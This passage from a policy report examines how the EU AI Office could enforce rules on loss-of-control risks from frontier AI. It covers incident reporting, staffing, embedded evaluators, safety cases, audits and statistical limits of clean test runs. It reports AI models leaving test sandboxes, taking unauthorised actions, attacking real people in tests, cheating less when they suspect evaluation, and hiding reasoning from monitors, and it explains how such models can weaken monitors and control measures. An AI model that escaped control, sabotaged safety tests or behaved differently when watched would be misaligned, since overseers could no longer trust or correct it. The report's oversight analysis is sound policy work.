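It is also unclear which deadline applied. If the agents' unauthorised internet access was a serious cybersecurity breach, OpenAI had five days to report it after learning of it. If not, the incident does not fit any other category well, because the others all require serious harm or disruption. OpenAI has promised its own framework for disclosing misalignment incidents, which could cover such cases, but a company can change its own framework at any time.

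The Commission published a template for serious incident reports in November 2025, so OpenAI had guidance on what to include. But a template could not have helped with the larger problem TNW identified, that outside researchers found the wiki activity before any regulator did. A duty to report depends on the company noticing what its models are doing and being willing to admit it.

#### RubyGems

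In May, OpenAI's models also left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages for the programming language Ruby. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*) that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in touch with OpenAI, but that the company had filed no formal report. Soares says the Act required one. Euractiv is more cautious, noting that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it.

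#### Cases that could escape reporting

A company could most easily leave an incident unreported if it involved only unreleased models, stayed inside the company and caused no immediate damage. Covert sabotage of safety research fits that description well, and self-exfiltration by a research model might too. The Code lists self-exfiltration as a reportable breach, but if the Act does not cover the model, a company could say it has no legal duty to report it.

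Küsters proposes that the Commission clarify how companies should report incidents from pre-release tests, through the Code, guidance on Article 55 or a separate mechanism. He points to aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones. New guidance would be quickest, and signatories have already agreed to interpret the Code in line with it. But it could not override Article 2(8), so a company could still contest the duty in court.

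### The AI Office's staff and outside help

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July 2026. That is about one person for each company that received the August requests. If the unit concentrated on the 5 to 15 providers for which the Code's drafters wrote the chapter, it would have between two and seven people for each. A team of that size can read a Model Report closely and ask good questions, but it would struggle to search millions of transcripts, which Anthropic did to look for break-ins by its own models.

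Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, told Soares that the office already has the legal powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and technical expertise. He has a reason to defend a law he helped write, but the staffing figure supports his point about resources.

#### The scientific panel

The office can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, whom the Commission appointed in June 2026 for two-year terms, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel helped write the October questions to OpenAI and Anthropic and is planning work on loss of control, among other areas.

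The panel can also act on its own initiative. By simple majority, it can issue a formal alert about a model, which allows the Commission to request information, evaluate the model or request measures, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act, according to Stieffatre's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. If a third of its members agree, the panel can also ask the Commission to request information on its behalf. But members need some reason for concern before they can use either power, and they see little of what happens inside a company.

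#### Whistleblowers and contractors

According to Mätzler, the AI Office has launched tools for whistleblowers and for complaints, and a channel through which businesses that build on a model can report problems. People who work at the AI companies see more than the office does. If a company finds sabotage by its model and decides not to disclose it, a whistleblower may be the office's only source.

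The office also planned to hire contractors through a €9.08 million tender for technical work. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes the tender's six lots, one of which deals with loss of control. The tasks in that lot include workshops to model how the risk could unfold, tools for evaluating models, a standard procedure and template for assessing the risk, and ongoing monitoring. Another lot pays for software the office can use to test agents.

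If the lots were equal, each would be worth about €1.5 million. That could pay for a small team and some useful tests, but it is far less than a frontier developer spends on safety. Contractors might also lack independence, because few organisations know how to test for loss of control and many of them also work with the companies. A contractor that helped a company design a safeguard should not assess that safeguard for the AI Office.

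A similar concern applies to the external evaluators that companies choose under the Code. The AI Office has been working with experts on requirements for these evaluators' independence and qualifications, which the European Commission calls critical for the credibility of the arrangement. Clear requirements would make it harder for a company to pick a friendly evaluator or claim it could find no suitable one.

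### Placing evaluators inside companies

Testing a model from Brussels through an API reveals little about the company's internal safeguards. The AI Office would not see which accounts the company's AI agents use, how staff respond to alerts or whether an agent has altered a log. It has invited specialists to a workshop on another approach, embedded evaluations, according to the registration page for the European Commission's *European AI Office workshop on embedded evaluations of GPAI models*. Such evaluations would presumably take place within the company's own systems. In the most ambitious version, the EU would station its own teams inside the companies.

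The independent inquiry into the Hugging Face attack shows why this could help. Its investigators learned things from transcripts and message logs that no outsider could have discovered by testing the finished model. Unlike those investigators, an EU team could choose its own questions and examine the safeguards before an incident as well as after one.

Permanent teams might need a firmer legal basis than the Act provides. Article 92 allows access to a model by technical means, but it does not give the AI Office a general right to inspect a company's premises. The EU's Digital Services Act gives the Commission that right over the largest online platforms. A company could host a team voluntarily, or offer a commitment to host one, which the Commission would then make binding. Otherwise, the EU would probably have to amend the law.

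#### Confidentiality

Evaluators inside a company would see unreleased products, training methods and perhaps customers' data. The AI Act obliges the Commission and its experts to protect trade secrets, but an expert who later joins a competitor will still know what they learned. The risk is greater with contractors and academics than with permanent officials. Restrictions on later employment would reduce it but would also make it harder to recruit people with rare skills. Most of the leading developers are American, and US national security law might prevent them from showing some material to EU officials.

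#### Security

Each new person with access is another possible insider threat. An EU team of five would noticeably increase the number of people with access under the strictest limits that RAND's experts favoured. The team's laptops might also be easier to break into than the company's servers.

This objection is much stronger against giving the team the weights than against letting it see the safeguards. To judge whether a sandbox or a monitor works, the team would mainly need supervised use of the model and records of permissions, alerts and test runs. It could read the records on the company's own computers, without being able to change or copy them. The company could also extend its background checks to the EU's staff.

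#### Cost

A team of four at each of ten companies would need 40 people, more than the whole evaluation unit had in July. The companies would have to assign engineers to help them, and might have to delay some work while the team examined it. This would be harder for small developers than for OpenAI or Google. The AI Office could reduce these demands by sending teams only to the companies with the most capable models, or only for a few weeks after a serious incident. Short visits would also give the evaluators less time to grow close to the people they check, but companies could prepare for them in ways they could not for a permanent team.

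## How to judge whether control measures are sufficient

The Code sets no numerical limit on risk. A provider may go ahead with a model only if its risks are "acceptable", but the provider writes and justifies its own criteria for what is acceptable. Control measures are sufficient under the Code when the remaining risk meets those criteria with a safety margin. The AI Office can therefore argue either that a provider's criteria are too weak or that its control measures do not meet them.

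### The acceptance standard

Measure 4.1 applies to each risk separately and to the "overall systemic risk". One escaped model could contribute to both loss of control and cyber offence, so a company that shows each risk is acceptable must still show that the overall risk is.

Samwald and colleagues don't specify the size of the safety margin, but they list what it must take into account. One item is the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", so a company's past mistakes should reduce its confidence in its current assessments. For example, Anthropic's first search for break-ins by its models missed one of the four now known, so the company should allow for another miss even if a later search finds nothing.

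A company can work out its safety margin by recalculating the risk with weaker safeguards. If its monitor caught 90% of planted sabotage in tests, the company could assume 70% in practice and check whether the risk is still acceptable. For self-exfiltration, which may be irreversible, it would be wise to assume that one barrier has failed completely. If the failure of a single safeguard would make the risk unacceptable, the company has hardly any margin.

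### How far the AI Office can question the criteria

Criteria are easiest to challenge when they break an explicit rule, for instance because nobody could measure whether a model has reached a tier. The AI Office can also challenge a company's reasoning, because the tiers must be "appropriate" and the company must justify how its criteria ensure that risks are acceptable. Suppose a company's only tier above its current models is for models that can run an entire AI laboratory unaided. This satisfies the rule that there must be at least one tier the model has not reached, but the tier is unsuitable for managing the risk of sabotaged safety tests, because a much less capable model could sabotage them.

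The level of risk a company accepts is much harder to challenge. A company might accept a one in 1,000 chance per year that a model escapes with its weights, while the AI Office would accept only one in 100,000. The Code gives no number that either could cite. The office could rely on Article 55 directly, since following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The company would reply that the Commission endorsed a Code that leaves this choice to providers. No Commission decision has settled the point.

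The AI Office could better judge whether control measures are sufficient if it could compare companies. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that companies present many value judgements as if they were technical. For example, when OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's capabilities, it counted refusals as successes, assuming the model could do the task but was unwilling. That is a cautious choice, but another company could count refusals as failures and report a lower score for an equally capable model.

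Martino Lena proposes that the office keep a public list of the points where companies make such choices, and require them to disclose what they chose. A company whose choices differed sharply from its competitors' would have to explain why, although this would not set a limit on risk. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* describes a similar problem with biological risk, where companies use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. Comparing safeguards against sabotage is probably harder, because companies have less experience testing them.

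### Steps in an assessment

Suppose a company uses an agent to write and grade safety tests for its next model, and also sells that agent as a coding tool. The company argues in its Model Report that a monitor, a sandbox and human reviewers make the risks of sabotage and self-exfiltration acceptable. The AI Office could check that argument in the following steps.

#### Name the scenarios

The company should describe separately what could go wrong in training, internal use and public use, because the agent's access and safeguards differ in each. In training and testing, researchers may run a model without its usual safeguards, as OpenAI did in July 2026. In internal use, the agent could weaken the tests for its successor. In public use, it has less access to the company's secrets but many more opportunities to cause harm elsewhere.

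One of the Code's recitals calls for assessments to consider the software around a model and the computing power available when it runs. A useful scenario therefore specifies how long an agent works, how many copies run at once and what they can connect to.

#### Find out what the decision depends on

Under Appendix 3.3, the more a company's decision depends on a safety mitigation, the more thoroughly the company must test that mitigation. The AI Office could ask, for each safeguard, whether the company would still proceed without it. The Model Report is a starting point, because it must compare the risks with mitigations in place to the risks with the model "fully elicited", meaning that testers have brought out everything it can do. If the two levels of risk differ greatly, the company is relying heavily on its safeguards.

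A developer may rely mainly on a model's alignment rather than on control measures. According to Martino Lena, OpenAI reported that monitoring Astra's reasoning had become harder and less reliable, but released the model and treated its alignment as the main safeguard. In a case like that, further tests of the monitor would reveal little about whether the release was justified, so the office would need to examine the evidence for alignment.

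#### Write down the assumptions

Each safeguard works only under certain conditions, and the company should state them precisely enough for someone to test whether they hold. An engineer can check the claim "The monitor receives every command the agent runs, including those run by programs it starts", but "Our monitor is robust" is too vague. Anthropic ran cybersecurity tests on the assumption that the models had no internet access, but some of them did, and a simple check would have shown this.

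In the invented company, human review works only if the reviewers have enough time to read the agent's tests and know enough to notice what is missing. That is probably not the case if each reviewer approves 200 tests a day.

#### Test the safeguards against an opponent

The Code requires safety mitigations to withstand "adversarial pressure", and its two examples, jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks, are things people do to models. A control measure is meant to withstand attacks by the model itself, so the company should have a capable model try to get sabotaged work past the monitor and the reviewers, in a setting where it can do no harm. Testers should assume the model knows how the safeguards work, because it may have read the company's documentation or helped write the code.

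The measured escape rate also depends on whether the company counts all runs or only those in which the model tried to escape. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on work by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a test of a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 in a simulated sandbox with weak protection. The model refused to try to escape in 64% of runs, and 45% of its attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The 45% figure is better for judging the safeguards because it doesn't depend on how often the model refuses.

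#### Check the quality of the tests

Appendix 3 requires a company's tests to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the results are accurate for the test setting, which requires a large enough sample and no leaked answers, among other things. External validity means the results are a good guide to behaviour outside the test. Results are reproducible if other people can get consistent results using the same method.

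A test in which a monitor catches 99% of obvious faults may have excellent internal validity and still be weak evidence that the monitor would catch subtle sabotage. The company should also test under the conditions of real use. If its agents work for two days with dozens of tools, a ten-minute test with three tools is not enough. The Code suggests that evaluators need at least 20 business days for most risks and methods.

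Testers must also get the model to perform at its best, which the Code calls elicitation. In control tests, this includes getting it to attempt sabotage as well as it can. If the model performs below its ability, the monitor looks better than it is, so the company needs evidence that the model was using its full ability.

#### Ask what would void the justification

Measure 7.2 requires the company to list the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. These should be specific, such as the monitor's catch rate falling below 80% in a monthly test or agents gaining permission to change the grading software. "If new risks emerge" is too vague to be useful. When one of these conditions occurs, the company has to update its Model Report. Under Measure 4.2, it must also act if it can reasonably foresee that the risk will soon become unacceptable, even if the catch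 rate has not yet fallen below 80%.

#### Follow an alarm to its end

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that monitoring prevents harm by triggering automatic safeguards or human review. A monitor therefore gives no protection if nobody responds to its alerts. In July 2026, UK AISI discovered that models had exceeded the limits of its own tests. It ended all the runs and isolated the relevant machines within an hour of the alert. The AI Office could ask a company to demonstrate a similar ability by sending a harmless false alert at night and timing the response.

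False alarms matter too. A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of 100,000 daily actions produces 1,000 false alarms a day, and staff who see that many may start dismissing alarms without checking them.

The office should also find out who can stop the agent. Someone whose bonus depends on a launch date should not decide alone whether an alarm is real. Under Measure 8.1, a company can be presumed compliant if, among other things, the executive who monitors systemic risk does not also run research or products. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) treats this measure as the part of Commitment 8 most in need of clarification and offers a detailed checklist.

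### What clean test results can show

Suppose the company tests its agent in 300 runs and the agent never tries to weaken a safety test. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent runs would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper bound after *n* runs without a failure is 3/*n*.

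| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in 10,000 real runs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The true rate may be much lower than the bound, or even zero, but 300 runs without a failure cannot rule out 100 failures in 10,000 real runs. A single failure in the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

Large numbers of runs also take a long time to check. A person who spent ten minutes looking for subtle sabotage in each of 30,000 runs would need 5,000 hours, or about three working years. The company would probably use a model for most of the checking, and would then need evidence that this model was reliable.

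The runs must also be independent and representative. UK AISI found 19 unauthorised actions in its July tests, but they occurred in only 10 of 122 runs, so counting them as 19 separate failures would overstate the evidence. The share of runs with unauthorised actions was 8% overall, but 21% for Claude Mythos 5 (9 of 43) and 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol (1 of 35). These rates don't apply directly to ordinary use, because they come from cyber-attack tests with internet access.

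#### Combining two safeguards

Suppose the monitor and the human reviewers each miss 10% of sabotaged tests. If their mistakes are independent, 1% of sabotaged tests get past both. But the faults that fool the monitor may also be hard for people to see. If the reviewers miss 60% of the sabotaged tests that the monitor misses, 6% get past both, even though each safeguard still misses only 10% overall.

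To find out which figure is right, the company has to test the reviewers on cases the monitor missed. It could plant 1,000 known faults, of which the monitor would miss about 100, and mix those 100 into the reviewers' ordinary work. Planting only 100 faults would leave about ten for the reviewers. If they missed six of those ten, their true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%.

### What weakens the inference

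#### Models that suspect a test

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that a pre-release Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be under evaluation in 96% of cases in an alignment evaluation. This could make clean results much weaker evidence of safety. Suppose 300 runs are clean, but the model suspects a test in 96% of them and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 12 runs show how it behaves when it suspects nothing. Twelve clean runs give an upper bound of about 22% on the rate of bad behaviour, instead of the 1% that 300 would give. The company would need about 7,500 runs to get back to 1%.

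That is a worst case. A model may suspect a test without being sure of it, and may behave the same way regardless. If it also suspects tests during real work, it may behave well there too. The important question is therefore how much its behaviour differs between tests and real use.

There is some evidence that a model can behave better when it is told it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time, but only 7% when told that its task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with stronger safeguards against misuse. Peralice did the work in a couple of days, chose the most telling change from earlier experiments and calls the findings very tentative. Still, a company that saw only the 7% figure would underestimate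 the rate of cheating almost fivefold.

Anthropic has looked for this effect inside its models. In 43% of its behavioural audits of Mythos 5.2, a judge linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice the model made, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise tests, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

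Bad behaviour in a test is informative even when the model appears to think nothing is real. Järviniemi and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied why the model had attacked real people during AISI's July tests. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The researchers therefore recommend that evaluators treat such misconduct as important evidence.

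Another reason for caution about good behaviour in tests is that, as UK AISI has warned, a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success. A clean result could then mean that the model had no good opportunity for sabotage during the test.

#### Less visible reasoning

A monitor that reads reasoning can catch only what the model writes down. UK AISI estimated that, without written working, Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with six minutes for the best model AISI had tested before. AISI also found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their visible reasoning.

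Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected. A monitor may therefore catch less on the next model than it did on the one it was tested on. A company should report how well its monitor does both with and without access to the model's reasoning. If the monitor does poorly without it, the company's safety margin should allow for the reasoning becoming uninformative.

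#### Changes after testing

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and Mythos 5.2 ten weeks later. In peralice's experiment, mentioning a benchmark had barely changed the cheating rate of the previous version of Fable, which went from 57% to 53%. So a test that was accurate for one version could mislead a company about the next.

The Code requires a company to complete a new assessment before it releases a deliberate change that undermines its earlier justification. New tools, more computing power for each task and changes to the surrounding software can undermine that justification, just as new training can. Repeating every test after every change would be impractical, so the company should identify which assumptions a change affects and retest those. For example, if an agent gains access to a new internal service, the company needs to repeat the tests of its sandbox but may not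 need to repeat the tests of the human reviewers.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides it into four parts: the scope in which the argument holds, the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, and the evidence for those arguments. The developer writes the case, someone reviews it, and a decision-maker such as a board or regulator uses it. The reader should assume that the system is unsafe until the case shows otherwise.

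Unlike a company's Framework, a safety case concerns a particular system and must justify the Framework's thresholds. The company has to show that its model is below a threshold and explain why models below that threshold are safe.

As an illustration, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as at least a one in ten million chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people or more. Testing alone could not show that the risk is below that level, because by the rule of thumb for clean runs it would take about 30 million years of simulated operation without such an event. A safety case therefore has to combine tests with arguments about how harm could happen and what would stop it.

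#### The "low" rating for Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's assessments of misalignment risk resemble safety cases in form. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) put the risk at "very low, but not fully negligible". In April 2026 Anthropic rated the risk for Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". In August it raised the rating to "low", which its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 attributes to greater uncertainty after the disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic kept that rating when it released Mythos 5.2 in November.

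The November assessment describes changes from the fuller argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. That argument has eight main claims.

| Anthropic's claim, in brief | What would weaken it |
|---|---|
| Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Models hide abilities during tests or do hard tasks without visible reasoning |
| Expected harm from known misalignment is low | A known fault causes a serious incident |
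| Unknown, severe misalignment across most situations is very unlikely | Models behave well mainly because they recognise tests |
| Expected harm from unknown, severe misalignment in particular contexts is low | The tests leave out important contexts, such as very long tasks |
| Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | The monitors miss planted sabotage, or staff dismiss alerts |
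| Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophe from unknown, pervasive misalignment | A capable model defeats several safeguards in the same way |
| The list of threats is sufficient | An incident follows a path that nobody listed |
| The risk that someone deliberately engineered misalignment is low | There are signs of tampering with training |

Anthropic considers pervasive hidden misalignment "very unlikely", but considers its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophe if that judgement is wrong. The rating therefore depends more on the model being aligned than on control measures. The evidence for alignment comes partly from behavioural assessments, which test awareness undermines. Anthropic acknowledges this, and lists the possibility that test awareness is more common than it believes among the report's limitations.

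It is reassuring that Anthropic states the assessment's claims separately, so critics can attack them one at a time, and that it raised the rating when the evidence got worse. However, it did so only after real incidents, which suggests that its earlier assessments had not fully anticipated them.

Anthropic does not convert "low" into a probability, so an outsider cannot tell how much worse the evidence would have to be before the rating changed. Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with the rating, but complains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that such assessments are ultimately "a function of vibes", because Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then makes a judgement call. He noted in his newsletter, thezvi, that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have requested an external review of the August report but had not. The report does include a review by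 Claude, which may catch errors in the reasoning but is not independent evidence about Claude.

The "low" rating is a reasonable summary of informed opinion inside Anthropic. The AI Office could not conclude from the rating alone that the control measures are sufficient, because "low" is not the Code's standard. The office would also need to know why Anthropic considers a low risk acceptable, what safety margin it has added, and how the rating would change if the model's behaviour in tests turned out to be a poor predictor of its behaviour in real use.

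#### Objections to safety cases

Critics in other industries say that safety cases give false assurance because a good one is very hard to write or review. A company that wants to release a model has a strong incentive to look for evidence that the model is safe enough to release. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge the criticism and say there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. They add that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of much more dangerous AI systems.

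A company can reduce the bias by having a separate team write the best case against release. Anthropic already gives an internal stress-testing team the passages it removes from the public versions of its reports. Even a poor safety case may be useful to a regulator, because a weak step is easier to find in an explicit argument than in a collection of test scores. But the reviewer must be able to reject the safety case, and a small office that receives a 186-page argument a few days before a launch may only be able to check that all the parts are there.

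### Fixed technical standards

The AI Office could instead check whether companies meet fixed requirements, such as a minimum RAND security level or a maximum time for answering an alert. Every company would face the same rules, inspectors could check compliance quickly, and a company could not argue away an unfavourable result. Harmonised standards, once they exist, will also carry a presumption of conformity.

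The main objection to fixed rules is that a company can meet every one and still be unsafe. Industries such as energy and transport once relied on detailed design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics argued that these rules did not encourage developers to think about the safety of the whole system, and safety cases emerged as an alternative. AI also changes faster than those industries did. A rule written in 2025 that required companies to monitor models' reasoning might already need revising, because models can do more without reasoning. Martino Lena thinks it is too optimistic to expect regulators to set fixed safety standards at all.

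These are good reasons not to put a single number on acceptable risk, but some requirements should remain valid over time because they don't depend on how the model works. An agent should not be able to alter the logs that investigators rely on, and somebody should have the authority to stop it at any hour.

Standards for measuring how well safeguards work may be even more useful than standards for the safeguards themselves. If every company had to report how many sabotage attempts it planted, how many each of two safeguards missed, and how many both missed, the AI Office could compare the results without first deciding what score was good enough. For similar reasons, GovAI recommends a standard format for reporting biological risk.

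AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) proposes developing good practice with companies first and using it to inform formal standards later. This gives companies time to discover what works, but also considerable influence over the rules. The AI Office could limit that influence by inviting researchers who do not work for the companies to propose harder tests.

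### Independent audits

An outside auditor can check whether a company's claims are true. The Code defines an "independent external" evaluator as one that does not depend on the company financially, operationally or for management, and that reaches its conclusions free from the company's control. Under Measure 3.5, a company must give an adequate number of these evaluators free access to its most capable released model, including the version with the fewest safety mitigations, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one. The company normally cannot delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days.

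This access helps auditors study a model's abilities and tendencies, but it does not cover the company's internal safeguards. An auditor would need the same kind of records as an EU team placed inside the company, and a chance to test the safeguards in place, to judge them.

Martino Lena points out that adding experts to an audit does not help if they still grade against criteria the company set. This limits what an audit can settle, but many important claims are factual. If a company claims that its monitor covered 100% of an agent's actions and an auditor finds that it covered 60%, that is a problem under any criteria.

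Another objection is that auditors make mistakes and create new risks. A model attacked real people during tests by AISI, one of the most experienced testers in the world. Auditors are also short of time. The independent investigators of the Hugging Face attack had six days on OpenAI's premises, while the Code suggests 20 business days for an ordinary evaluation. These problems are reasons to make audits longer, keep them strictly secure, and publish what the auditor did not have time to examine.

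Payment is a harder problem, because a company that chooses and pays its auditor can hire a more agreeable one the next year. The AI Office could keep a list of qualified auditors, assign them to companies, and pay them from a common fund that the companies contribute to, although the shortage of independent experts would remain. Having a second auditor repeat even a small random sample of the tests would also help. If the first auditor reported that reviewers caught 90 of 100 planted faults, and the second found that they caught only 12 of 20 similar ones, the AI Office would have good reason to ask for the full records.
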